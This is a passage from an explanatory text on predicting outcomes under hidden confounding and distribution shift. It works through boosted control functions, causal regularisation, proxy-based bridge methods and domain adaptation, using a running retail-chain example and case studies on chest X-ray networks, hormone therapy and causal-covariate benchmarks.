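The vouchers change advertising budgets but not staff hours. The analyst therefore can't find θ, because a shop with more staff also tends to have more demand, and no lottery varies staff hours independently of demand.

But a planner who is worried only about changes in the vouchers doesn't need θ. Such changes leave the relationship between staff hours and demand as it was, so staff hours can safely serve as a clue to demand. On average, half of any gap in staff hours comes from demand, and a unit of demand is worth 2, so the rule

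X + (θ + 1)S

uses the clue in full. It depends only on the sum θ + 1, which the data do determine. Its error is H − W + E, with an MSE of 3 whatever happens to the vouchers. The structural function, X + θS, has an MSE of 5, so here f is neither identifiable nor worst-case optimal.

The naive regression uses both covariates to infer demand and gives 1.4X + (θ + 0.8)S, with an MSE of 2.6 at home. If every shop abroad receives a top-up t instead of a lottery voucher, its MSE there is 2.44 + 0.16t², which exceeds the safer rule's MSE of 3 once t is above about 1.9. The safer rule therefore has an MSE 0.4 higher at home and predicts better abroad only if the shift is fairly large.

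The boosted control function is the general form of this rule. It adds to f the best prediction of U from the combinations of covariates that the outside variables do not move. If the outside variables move the covariates in every direction, there are no such combinations and the rule is f. If they do not move the covariates at all, the rule is E[Y | X].

An analyst can estimate it in three steps:

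1. Regress each covariate on the outside variables and save the residuals. This also shows which combinations of covariates the outside variables do not move. In the example, staff hours are unrelated to the vouchers.
2. Fit the outcome as a function of the covariates plus a function of the residuals, as in the control function method. In the example, this gives a coefficient of 1 on the advertising budget.
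3. Subtract the part of the outcome that the second step attributes to the covariates that do move, and regress the remainder on the combinations that do not. Here the analyst regresses Y − X on S and finds θ + 1.

The final rule uses only the covariates, so the planner can apply it to new shops without knowing their vouchers. The paper's own algorithm, ControlTwicing, estimates the functions with flexible machine-learning methods.

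If the analyst wrongly concludes in the first step that the outside variables do not affect staff hours, the rule will rely on a clue that can change. The same happens if the new environment changes something that never changed in the old one. For example, if a new rota abroad adds s to every shop's staff hours, regardless of demand, the MSE of the rule is 3 + s². Once s exceeds about 1.4, the structural function would again be the better predictor, if anyone knew it.

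*Boosted Control Functions* compares the method with ordinary and robust prediction methods on simulated and real data, including California house prices. A theoretical guarantee does not ensure good results on real data. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that methods designed for new environments often underperform on real tabular data where hidden confounding shifts. Boosting models handle those shifts better. These models add up many small prediction rules and are unrelated to boosted control functions.

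### Causal regularisation

Both methods so far require a measured anchor or outside variable. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use two environments and compare how much the variables vary and covary in each. Their estimator moves between the naive fit to the pooled data and the residual-moment estimate from the previous section. With one covariate that averages zero in both environments, it minimises

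average MSE in the two environments + (γ/2) × |difference in Var(X)| × (b − b\*)²

where b\* is the residual-moment slope. So the penalty pulls the slope towards b\*, and pulls harder if X varies much more in one environment than in the other.

Take the two regions where managers' whims, V, have variance 1 and 3. The pooled naive slope is 5/3 and b\* is 1, and the estimator gives

b = 1 + 2/(3 + γ)

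The slope is 1.5 for γ = 1 and 1.25 for γ = 5. With several covariates, some may vary more in the first environment and others in the second. The estimator then uses the absolute value of each difference, so the penalty is never negative.

Berarducci and colleagues prove that the penalised loss equals the worst MSE over a set of new environments, much as in anchor regression. They define the set by limiting the variances and covariances of X and Y. In the example, it includes every region in which the variance of V is at most 2 + γ and nothing else has changed. The proof needs no causal assumptions and holds even if the true relationship is curved, because the set is defined by the numbers that determine a line's MSE. The analyst still has to judge whether a real new environment will fall inside the set.

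As γ grows, the estimate approaches a causal effect only under stronger assumptions. For hidden confounding, the important assumption is that Cov(X, U) is the same in both environments, as the residual-moment method requires. Their theorem also assumes that the average of Y given its direct causes is the structural line, which rules out hidden confounding of those causes. The running example violates this second assumption, but the slope still reaches 1 because a constant Cov(X, U) is enough. In one of their simulations, the second environment shifts the outcome as well as two covariates. The causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but the estimates move towards 0.44 and −0.92.

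When the assumptions do hold, raising γ reduces the bias in the estimated effect but usually makes the estimate noisier, especially if the two environments are similar. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, using the penalty on the held-out data instead of the prediction error. With unlimited data this criterion would always select the largest γ, so the planner can use it to balance bias against noise, but not to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection. In two of their simulations it selected 30, the largest value they considered.

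Berarducci and colleagues compared causal regularisation with least squares on gene activity in human retinal cells, using nine genes to predict a tenth. One training environment had 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention, and the other had 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes. The test data came from 417 interventions that were not in the training data. Least squares had the lower MSE in about 75% of them, mostly by small margins. When the team cut each training environment to 100 cells, causal regularisation did better in about 77%, with its largest gains where least squares failed badly.

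They explain that least squares is already precise in the large sample and that many test environments resembled the training data. The reversal is still a little surprising, because a penalty that reduces bias but adds noise should be most useful when data are plentiful.

A second experiment used a light tunnel, a physical apparatus built so that researchers know which variables cause which. The task, repeated for every pair of 53 environments, was to find the five direct causes of one sensor reading among 17 covariates. Cross-validation chose a positive γ for 857 of the 1,378 pairs. In those pairs, causal regularisation found 3.19 of the five causes on average and least squares found 3.23. Causal regularisation wrongly selected about 32% of the other covariates, compared with 36% for least squares, which is a modest improvement. Berarducci and colleagues report an extremely small p-value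 for it, but the pairs share environments and so are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

### Only the kinds of shift seen in training

Anchor regression and causal regularisation use different features of the data. In both regions above, the average error is zero whatever the slope. If the analyst treats the region label as an anchor, the anchor regression penalty therefore has no effect and the slope stays at 5/3.

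Causal regularisation has the opposite problem with the vouchers. It compares average squares and products, which are the same in both groups even though budgets average +1 among winners and −1 among the other shops. Its slope therefore also stays at 5/3 for every γ. If the analyst measured the top-up as 2 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the average squares and products would differ between the groups and the slope would approach 1, so whether the method works can depend on the choice of zero point. According to Berarducci and colleagues, a related method called DRIG handles changes in both averages and variances, but it assumes a linear system and needs one environment without interventions.

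No choice of γ can make up for a kind of shift that is missing from the training data. Suppose the analyst's anchor is a region label, and regions differ in average demand but not in vouchers. The same formula then moves the slope up from 2 towards 3, the best slope when average demand may shift without limit. The table compares the results of anchor regression using each of the two anchors, both with variance 1, when γ is 5. In each new environment, either all budgets or average demand rises by 2, and nothing else differs from the original running example.

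| Line | Slope | MSE if budgets shift by 2 | MSE if average demand shifts by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, vouchers as anchor | 9/7 | 4.35 | 15.78 |
| Anchor regression, regions with different demand as anchor | 19/7 | 15.78 | 4.35 |
| Naive line from the original records | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Structural line | 1 | 5 | 21 |

Each anchor regression is the best of the four lines for the shift its anchor produced, but much worse than the naive line for the other shift. Raising γ sharpens this contrast. The planner can therefore use γ to prepare for shifts larger than any on record, but only if the records already contain shifts of the same kind.

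Many new environments may fall outside the protected set. Berarducci and colleagues classified the 417 unseen interventions on retinal cells by their approximate similarity to the full training data. They placed 121 in the smallest set, with γ = 0, and another 77 in the set for the γ chosen by cross-validation. The other 219, more than half, fell outside that set, so the worst-case guarantee did not apply to them.

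## Using measured proxies for the hidden confounder

Anchor regression and the related methods protect a forecast by relying less on the budget as a sign of demand. Head office could instead measure something that tracks demand more directly. An earlier section used an index of passengers at the nearest railway station as a negative control. The same index can serve as a proxy, a measured variable that carries information about the hidden confounder. Let

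W = H + N

where N is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

### What the proxy adds

The budget and the index are now two equally noisy readings of demand. The best guess of H is (X + W)/3, where the divisor is 3 rather than 2 because the guess also leans towards the average demand of zero. The best predictor of sales is therefore

X + 2(X + W)/3 = 5X/3 + 2W/3

The regression that controls for the index has an MSE of about 2.33 in the training environment, compared with 3 for the naive line. Adding the index lowers the slope on the budget from 2 to 5/3, which removes a third of the bias, but the slope is still far above the true return on advertising, which is 1.

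If the mean of H moves to m, the rule's MSE becomes 2.33 + 4m²/9, which grows less than half as fast as the naive line's. When the confounder link reverses, the MSE is 5.89, about half the naive line's.

The proxy also brings a risk. Suppose the railway replaces its ticket gates with occasional head counts, and the variance of N rises to 9. The rule's MSE then also becomes 5.89, although demand, budgets and sales behave as before. The naive line doesn't use the index, so its MSE stays at 3.

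An analyst who knows the structural slope can use the proxy in another way. The best guess of demand from the index alone is W/2, which adds W to expected sales, so the rule predicts sales as X + W. Its error is H − N + E, which does not contain X, so its MSE is 3 however head office sets the budgets, even by lottery or with the link to demand reversed. The naive line has the same MSE in the original environment. But this rule relies more heavily on the index, and its MSE would be 11 if the variance of N rose to 9.

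### When only the distribution of the confounder changes

All these rules have fixed coefficients, but the planner can update them with some data from the new environment, even without sales figures. Most work on this relies on the latent-shift assumption that environments differ only in the distribution of H, while the distribution of X, W and Y given H stays the same. In the chain, busy weeks may be more common abroad, but managers, passengers and customers must respond to a busy week as they do at home.

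*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting a drone's flight speed from its design. Unmeasured manufacturing quality affects both the design and the speed, but an inspector's rough rating can serve as a proxy for quality when a new manufacturer appears.

The method uses a bridge function h(x, w). At each value of X, its average over the proxy must equal the average outcome in every training environment:

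E_e[h(x, W) | X = x] = E_e[Y | X = x]

Suppose head office has records from two regions, with average demand 0 and 2.

1. In each region, regress sales and the index on the budget. The sales lines are 2x and 2x + 2, and the index lines are x/2 and x/2 + 1.
2. Find the bridge that turns the index lines into the sales lines. At the same budget, the second region has an index higher by 1 and sales higher by 2, so the coefficient on w is 2. The coefficient on x must then be 1, which gives h(x, w) = x + 2w.
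3. Collect budgets and index values from the new country, and regress the index on the budget there. If average demand is m, the line is (x + m)/2.
4. Put this line into the bridge. The result is x + 2(x + m)/2 = 2x + m, which is exactly E[Y | X] in the new country.

This works because the noise in the index averages out, so the average index at any budget equals average demand there. The forecast has an MSE of 3 for every m, which is lower than that of the fixed rule 5X/3 + 2W/3 once m exceeds about 1.2. (A planner who also uses each new shop's own index can get back to 2.33, with the rule X + 2(X + W + m)/3.)

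With only one region, step 2 would have many solutions. Both 2x and 5x/3 + 2w/3 satisfy the equation at home, but they give different forecasts abroad. According to *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025), in 2023 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues handled a single training environment by requiring another measured variable through which X affects Y. Tsai and colleagues later showed that several sufficiently diverse environments can replace that variable.

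The table compares the fixed rule with the bridge method, assuming the planner has plenty of data on budgets and the index from the new country. The second column lists what the planner could notice in those data.

| Change from the training environment | Trace in X and W | MSE of 5X/3 + 2W/3 | MSE of the bridge forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.33 | 3 |
| Average demand rises by 2 | Both averages rise by 2 | 4.11 | 3 |
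| All budgets rise by 2 | Only the average of X rises | 4.11 | 3 |
| Link reversed | Covariance goes from 1 to −1 | 5.89 | 3 |
| Lottery sets budgets, with variance 2 | Covariance goes from 1 to 0 | 4.11 | 5 |
| Variance of N rises to 9 | Variance of W goes from 2 to 10 | 5.89 | 3 |
| Index reads 2 too high | Only the average of W rises | 4.11 | 19 |
| Confounder effect is 4 | None | 9 | 11 |

The index shows whether demand rose or every budget was topped up, which cannot be determined from budgets alone. The latent-shift assumption excludes changes in how managers set budgets, but the bridge still works under such changes because step 3 re-estimates the relation between index and budget. When budgets are set by lottery, the bridge has an MSE of 5, the lowest that any forecast from X alone can reach.

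But the bridge depends on the index and sales responding to demand as they did before. If the station counter reads 2 too high, the method treats the excess as extra demand and adds 4 to every sales forecast. If sales start responding more strongly to demand, the change doesn't show up in the budgets or the index, so no method that uses only those data can adjust.

### Proxies that miss some differences in demand

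The standard theory requires completeness, which roughly means that the proxy carries enough information to distinguish every relevant change in the distribution of H. Suppose demand can be quiet, busy or very busy, but the trains are equally full in busy and very busy weeks. The index then can't separate those two levels, so completeness fails.

Rahiminasab and colleagues group confounder levels into the same class when the proxy cannot tell them apart. Here the classes are quiet weeks and full-train weeks. They prove that the data can still determine E[Y | X] in the new environment if the training environments mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions. This requires at least as many training environments as classes.

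Their result also requires that any differences in demand that matter for sales show up as differences between classes. Suppose sales are higher in very busy weeks than in busy ones. If half of the full-train weeks at home are very busy, but nearly all of those abroad are, the forecasts for abroad will be too low. Rahiminasab and colleagues list this among the cases where their approach fails. The analyst may not notice, because with two regions and two classes the equations for the bridge always have a solution. A third region could reveal the problem if its full-train weeks have a different mix of busy and very busy weeks.

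They tested a method based on this theory on five datasets, simulating the confounder, the proxy and the outcome in all five. In one test with a continuous proxy and the largest shift, the new method had an MSE of 0.40, compared with 1.09 for an earlier proxy method and 0.73 for a regression fitted to a few labelled cases (cases with known outcomes) from the new environment. At the smallest shift, that regression was slightly better than the new method, with an MSE of 0.073 against 0.080. The new method also used a few labelled cases from the new environment to adjust its bridge, but the earlier proxy method did not, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the gain comes from handling imperfect proxies.

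### Transferring an effect instead of a forecast

The finance director wants to know what average sales abroad would be if head office set every budget to x. The analyst can also calculate this from the bridge, by averaging it over all index values in the new country instead of those observed at budget x. The average index is m, so the answer is x + 2m, while the forecast for a shop whose manager chose x is 2x + m. To calculate x + 2m, the analyst needs only the index from the new country, not the budgets.

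Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a hidden confounder with a limited number of values. For each x, they look for weights a_e on the training environments that reproduce the proxy's overall distribution in the new one:

Σ a_e P_e(W = w | X = x) = P_new(W = w) for every w

The same weights then give the effect:

Σ a_e E_e[Y | X = x] = E_new[Y | do(X = x)]

Matching the proxy also matches the hidden confounder, demand. The weighted shops at budget x therefore have the same mix of demand as the whole new country, as they would if a lottery had assigned that budget.

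Suppose demand is either busy or quiet. At budget x, trains are full in 40% of shop-weeks in one region and 60% in another, and abroad they are full in 50% of all weeks. The weights are then 1/2 each, so the estimate is the simple average of the two regions' sales at that budget. If trains abroad were full in 70% of weeks, the weights would be −0.5 and 1.5. If the regional figures were also closer together, at 49% and 51%, the weights would be −9.5 and 10.5, and small sampling errors in the regional averages would cause large errors in the estimate.

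The theorem requires the proxy's distribution at each x to differ enough between environments that such weights exist for any new distribution of H. Without this condition, the data generally do not determine the effect. In simulations, the estimates got worse as the condition came closer to failing. An analyst can use the training data to measure how close the condition is to failing, and can treat the estimate with suspicion if it is close.

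Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues tried the method on searches for hotels on Expedia. They estimated how often users would click on a hotel placed first in the list, using the hotel's price range as a proxy for unmeasured features such as its distance from the city centre. Each hotel was an environment, with 25 for training and 18 as targets. Expedia had ranked the hotels at random in some searches, which gave a benchmark for the true effect. The average absolute error was 0.044, a small improvement on the 0.051 from pooling the training hotels without adjusting for confounding. In the model, price can affect clicks directly but can affect the hotel's position only through the hidden features. This assumption may not hold, because nobody outside Expedia knows whether its ranking algorithm used price.

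### Detecting a broken proxy

The bridge methods assume that the proxy still works in the new environment. Zuo and Wang try to check this from unlabelled covariates, that is, covariates without outcomes. Their environment-adaptive covariate selection needs training data from many environments, in some of which the proxy has already gone wrong. It has five steps:

1. Fit a regression for each candidate set of covariates, using the pooled training data.
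2. Measure the MSE of every regression in every training environment.
3. Summarise the covariates in each environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose a set with a low MSE from the summary alone.
5. In the new environment, calculate the summary and use the regression that the selector picks.

They used the simulation mentioned earlier, in which C is the measured cause, H the hidden one and W the proxy:

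Y = H + C + noise

W = H − C + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. In the test environments, Zuo and Wang moved the mean of H by up to 4, or added noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 to C or to the proxy W. Noise in C raises the variances of C and W equally, but noise in W raises only the variance of W. The variance of W minus the variance of C therefore shows whether the proxy has become noisier. This difference is 2 when nothing has changed. Dropping the proxy gives better predictions once the difference exceeds 4, provided that the mean of H has not moved and the regression gives the proxy a coefficient of 1/2, as it would after training on undisturbed data.

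Over 60 test environments, the selector had an average MSE of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. With only five training environments for each type of shift and very noisy outcomes, the selector did worse than always using the proxy (2.80 against 2.49). If no training environment had disturbed the proxy, the selector could not learn when to drop it, and its MSE was the same as that of always using the proxy.

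Zuo and Wang also compared the selector with a contextual predictor, a regression in which every coefficient can vary with the summary. The contextual predictor did better in the basic simulation, with an MSE of 1.81. After they added eight irrelevant covariates, its MSE rose to 3.02, while the selector's was 2.15. The contextual predictor has many more coefficients to estimate, and it has to extrapolate when a new environment lies outside the training range.

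The method gave mixed results in its two applications. For the Washington bike rentals described earlier, with each day as an environment, the selection method had an MSE of 33.78, about 4% lower than least squares (35.08). In practice, it averaged several regressions each day instead of picking one. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of covariates and had an MSE of 47.44. The contextual predictor had the lowest MSE, 30.37.

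The other application predicted the logarithm of people's incomes from American census data, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. The selection method had an MSE of 0.6140, the contextual predictor 0.6134 and least squares 0.6165, so the choice of method hardly mattered. But when Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with simple averages and spreads, the contextual predictor's MSE rose to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, where its MSE was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the selection method.

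In some cases no selector can work. In the simulation, adding noise of variance 8 to either the hidden cause H or the proxy W raises the variance of W from 3 to 11 and changes nothing else about the covariates. Keeping the proxy with a coefficient of 1/2 gives an MSE of 3.5 in both environments. Dropping it gives an MSE of 10 if the noise is in H, because the proxy has become more informative, and 2 if the noise is in W. Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on unlabelled covariates can choose correctly in both environments. This limit also applies to the contextual predictor.

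The chain can face the same problem. Suppose average demand abroad is higher by 2 and head office has cut every budget by 2. The budgets and the index then look the same as if demand were unchanged and the station counter read 2 too high. The best forecast from the budget is 2x + 4 in the first case and 2x in the second. The planner would need some sales figures from abroad, or a call to the station, to find out which is right.

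### Modelling the disturbance without a proxy

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Under Hidden Confounding*, use unlabelled data from the new environment but no proxy. They assume a linear structural function with slope β, a disturbance U that averages zero everywhere, and a covariance K between X and U that is the same in every environment, including the new one. With one covariate, their forecast is

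βx + K(x − average of X)/Var(X)

The second term is the best straight-line guess of U. The analyst estimates β and K from the training data and takes the average and variance of X from the new environment.

In the running example β is 1 and K is 2, so the forecast at home is 2x. In a region where the variance of managers' whims, V, is 3 instead of 1, Var(X) is 4 and the forecast becomes 1.5x. This is the best line for that region, with an MSE of 4, compared with 5 for both the naive and structural lines. If every budget instead rises by c, the forecast is 2x − c, which is again the best possible. García Meixide and Ríos Insua argue that an analyst who can adapt in this way does not need a worst-case compromise such as anchor regression, or a tuning parameter.

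That is right if K is constant and U still averages zero. If the link reverses, the distribution of budgets stays the same, so the method still predicts 2x, with an MSE of 11. If average demand rises by m, the method treats the higher budgets as a top-up and predicts 2x − m instead of 2x + m. Its MSE is then 3 + 4m², or 19 for m = 2, which is much worse than if the planner had kept the naive line.

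The method identifies β from differences between the average covariates of the training environments, much as if the environment label were an instrument. With p covariates, the environments' average vectors must span all p dimensions, and an intercept requires one more environment. With a single covariate and no intercept, one environment is enough if the average of X there is not zero, because β is then the average of Y divided by the average of X. This estimate depends entirely on U averaging exactly zero.

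The method's estimate of β also depends on what differs between the environments. If the training regions differ in average demand instead of top-ups, the method estimates β as 3 and K as −2. Its forecast for a new region with average demand m is then 3x − (x − m) = 2x + m, which is correct. So the method can forecast well under the kind of shift present in its training data, even though it estimates the effect of advertising at three times its true value.

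García Meixide and Ríos Insua tested it on data from SPRINT, an American trial of blood pressure treatment. They predicted patients' ten-year cardiovascular risk from age, blood pressure and body mass index, leaving out confounders such as smoking and diabetes. Across the ten clinical sites whose patients differed most from the others, its median MSE was 32.43, compared with 36.05 for least squares and 34.49 for the best version of DRIG. The test was fairly favourable to the method because the outcome was a risk score that researchers calculate from patients' characteristics with a standard formula. The effect of the omitted variables therefore could not change from site to site, as it might with actual heart attacks.

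*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* presents a Bayesian version of the method that adds prediction intervals. The intervals combine uncertainty about β and K with the variance left after predicting U (5 − 4/Var(X) in the running example). In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true outcome in 90% to 96% of cases, compared with 80% to 91% for least squares.

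When the average covariates barely satisfy the identification condition, the original estimates become extremely noisy or impossible to calculate, while the Bayesian estimates move towards the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data. This avoids numerical failure, but the analyst should then check whether the answer comes mostly from the prior.

The paper applies the method to body mass index in Spain, training on coastal provinces and using Madrid as the new environment. The 95% intervals contained 95% of the outcomes in Madrid. The method selected physical activity as the only cause among the measured habits, while least squares also found a significant association with having given up smoking. The causal conclusion requires that provinces affect body mass index only through the measured habits, which is doubtful if diets differ between provinces.

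## What real cases and benchmarks show

Unlike in the running example, we don't know the equations that generated real data, so it is harder to tell whether hidden confounding caused a prediction to fail or whether a causal method would have done better. Two medical cases and a large comparison of prediction methods give partial answers, and the comparison's results are mostly unfavorable to the causal methods.

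### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and 1.0% in a network of hospitals in Indiana. Mount Sinai's rate was high partly because most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

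Each hospital also leaves traces in its images. For example, technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. The hospital therefore affected both the covariates (the image) and the outcome (the label), so a network could predict the label from these traces without using information from the lungs.

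The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

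The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Most of this gap comes from pooling the two hospitals in the first test rather than from a failure to transfer. AUC is computed from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the pooled test, many pairs combine a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital. It also had a higher AUC in Indiana than either network trained on one hospital, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

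In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested the role of confounding more directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
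| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases, which left the 95% intervals for its two scores, 0.732 and 0.641, overlapping.

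The AUC also doesn't reflect errors in the level of the predictions, because it depends only on their order. When Zech and colleagues applied the network trained at Mount Sinai to NIH patients, the calibration slope was 0.047, so an increase of ten percentage points in the predicted risk went with an increase of only about half a point in the actual rate. A doctor who trusted the predicted risks would have been badly misled, even though the network still ranked patients moderately well.

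This case shows that a confounded fit can look much better in its training environment than it really is. Replacing it with the structural function from image to disease would not help with diagnosis. Pneumonia changes the image, but editing the image would not change whether the patient has pneumonia, so that function is flat. A hospital needs the part of the association that comes from the lungs, and balancing the training data is one way to get closer to it.

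The problem can also occur within one hospital. Mount Sinai used scanners from one manufacturer on its inpatient wards and from another in its emergency department. A network could tell the two groups of images apart without error, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, later found that a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period of the pandemic, so changes in the disease, the patients or the hospital's routines could all have contributed.

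Good results in new hospitals don't prove that a model is useful. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learns to detect the tubes could do well in every hospital that uses this treatment and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The X-ray networks had to predict an outcome, whereas doctors in the second case wanted to know the effect of changing a treatment, which is the finance director's kind of question. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues) reports that observational research suggested women who took hormones after menopause had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen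 plus progestin or a placebo. Over 5.6 years, the women assigned to hormones had more heart disease than those assigned to the placebo.

Hidden confounding is an obvious explanation. If healthier or wealthier women are more likely to take hormones, the omitted-variable formula gives a negative bias, which makes the treatment look protective. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* points out that ideas about youth and femininity strongly influence the choice of this therapy, and that these ideas may be correlated with unmeasured influences on health. It also mentions an observational study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status gave results similar to those of the trials.

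Besides confounding, the trial and many of the observational studies differed in when they began following women. The trial followed women from the day they started treatment, while many observational studies compared women already taking hormones with women who were not. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes this mismatch as a commonly cited reason for the conflicting results.

Timing can make two studies disagree even without confounding, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose hormones double a woman's annual risk of heart disease in the first year of use, from 4 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000, and have no effect after that. A five-year trial would find an average annual risk of (8 + 4 × 4)/5 = 4.8 in 1,000 among women on hormones, 20% higher than in the placebo group. A study comparing women who had already taken hormones for several years with non-users would find no difference.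 Both results would be correct, but only the trial would measure the effect of starting treatment.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with data from the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They copied the trial's design by comparing women who began hormone therapy with similar women who did not, and by keeping each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started. They concluded that differences in follow-up time and in time since menopause could explain much of the gap. Prentice and colleagues compared the trial's results with those for 53,054 women in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative. The heart disease results were much closer once they allowed for both confounding and the time since each woman had started treatment.

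Age may also matter. In *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008*, Hodis interprets the trials as showing that hormones may do more harm than good when women start them after age 60 and more than ten years after menopause. Women in observational studies had often started earlier.

Some of the gap probably came from confounding and some from treatment effects that vary with age and time, which the model Y = f(X) + U does not allow, so the case does not measure how large the confounding was. Even with all the confounding removed, an estimated effect may not carry over to other people. Randomisation gave an unbiased estimate of the average effect in the women who took part, but that average may be wrong for a woman of 51 who has just reached menopause.

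The case is famous because the observational studies appeared to be wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such studies mislead. *Results of Observational Studies* (Tai, Grey and Bolland, 2014) counted 2,007 associations in abstracts from the Nurses' Health Study alone, and 58% of them were statistically significant. To estimate the failure rate fairly, researchers would need to run trials on a representative sample of these associations, not only the ones that became controversial.

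### Causal covariates in 16 prediction tasks

Many researchers expected predictors based on causes to stay more accurate in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a person has diabetes, earns above a certain income or votes. Fourteen tasks came from TableShift, a public benchmark for predictions in new environments. The environments were regions of the United States in some tasks and groups of people in others.

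Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the covariates in each task. They called a covariate causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. Their "arguably causal" list also included covariates with a plausible but uncertain effect on the outcome, and those where causation may run in both directions. They called a covariate anti-causal if the outcome affects it but it does not affect the outcome.

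For diabetes, the causal covariates were education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their diet after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely. The strict lists were often very short, as the table shows.

| Task | All covariates | Arguably causal | Causal |
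|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The researchers fitted a range of models to each set of covariates, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to predict well in new environments. They tuned and selected the models using only data from the training environments, as a user would have to, and then measured accuracy in a new environment.

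In all 16 tasks, the models with all covariates had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal covariates came next, and those with only the causal covariates came last. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal covariates did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

The causal covariates did not generally make models more stable either. Stability is measured separately from accuracy because a less accurate model might still lose less accuracy in a new environment. In seven tasks, models with all covariates lost significantly less accuracy than models with causal covariates. The causal covariates clearly did better in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the same answer for everyone.

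Five tasks had anti-causal covariates. Used alone, these covariates predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal covariates improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Eight tasks had enough training environments to test causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation, and none of these methods improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal covariates. Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found any causes in only one. They cite earlier benchmarks on image and tabular data in which no method designed for new environments consistently beat ordinary training.

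To check whether one mistake in sorting the covariates could have affected the results, Nastl and Hardt removed causal covariates one at a time. They also added single covariates to the arguably causal lists and tested 500 random subsets of covariates for each task. The full set still did best except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether students answer questions correctly. The subsets that did better there all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this, but the skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support using only causal covariates. The main results also held under balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer outcome the same total weight as the common one.

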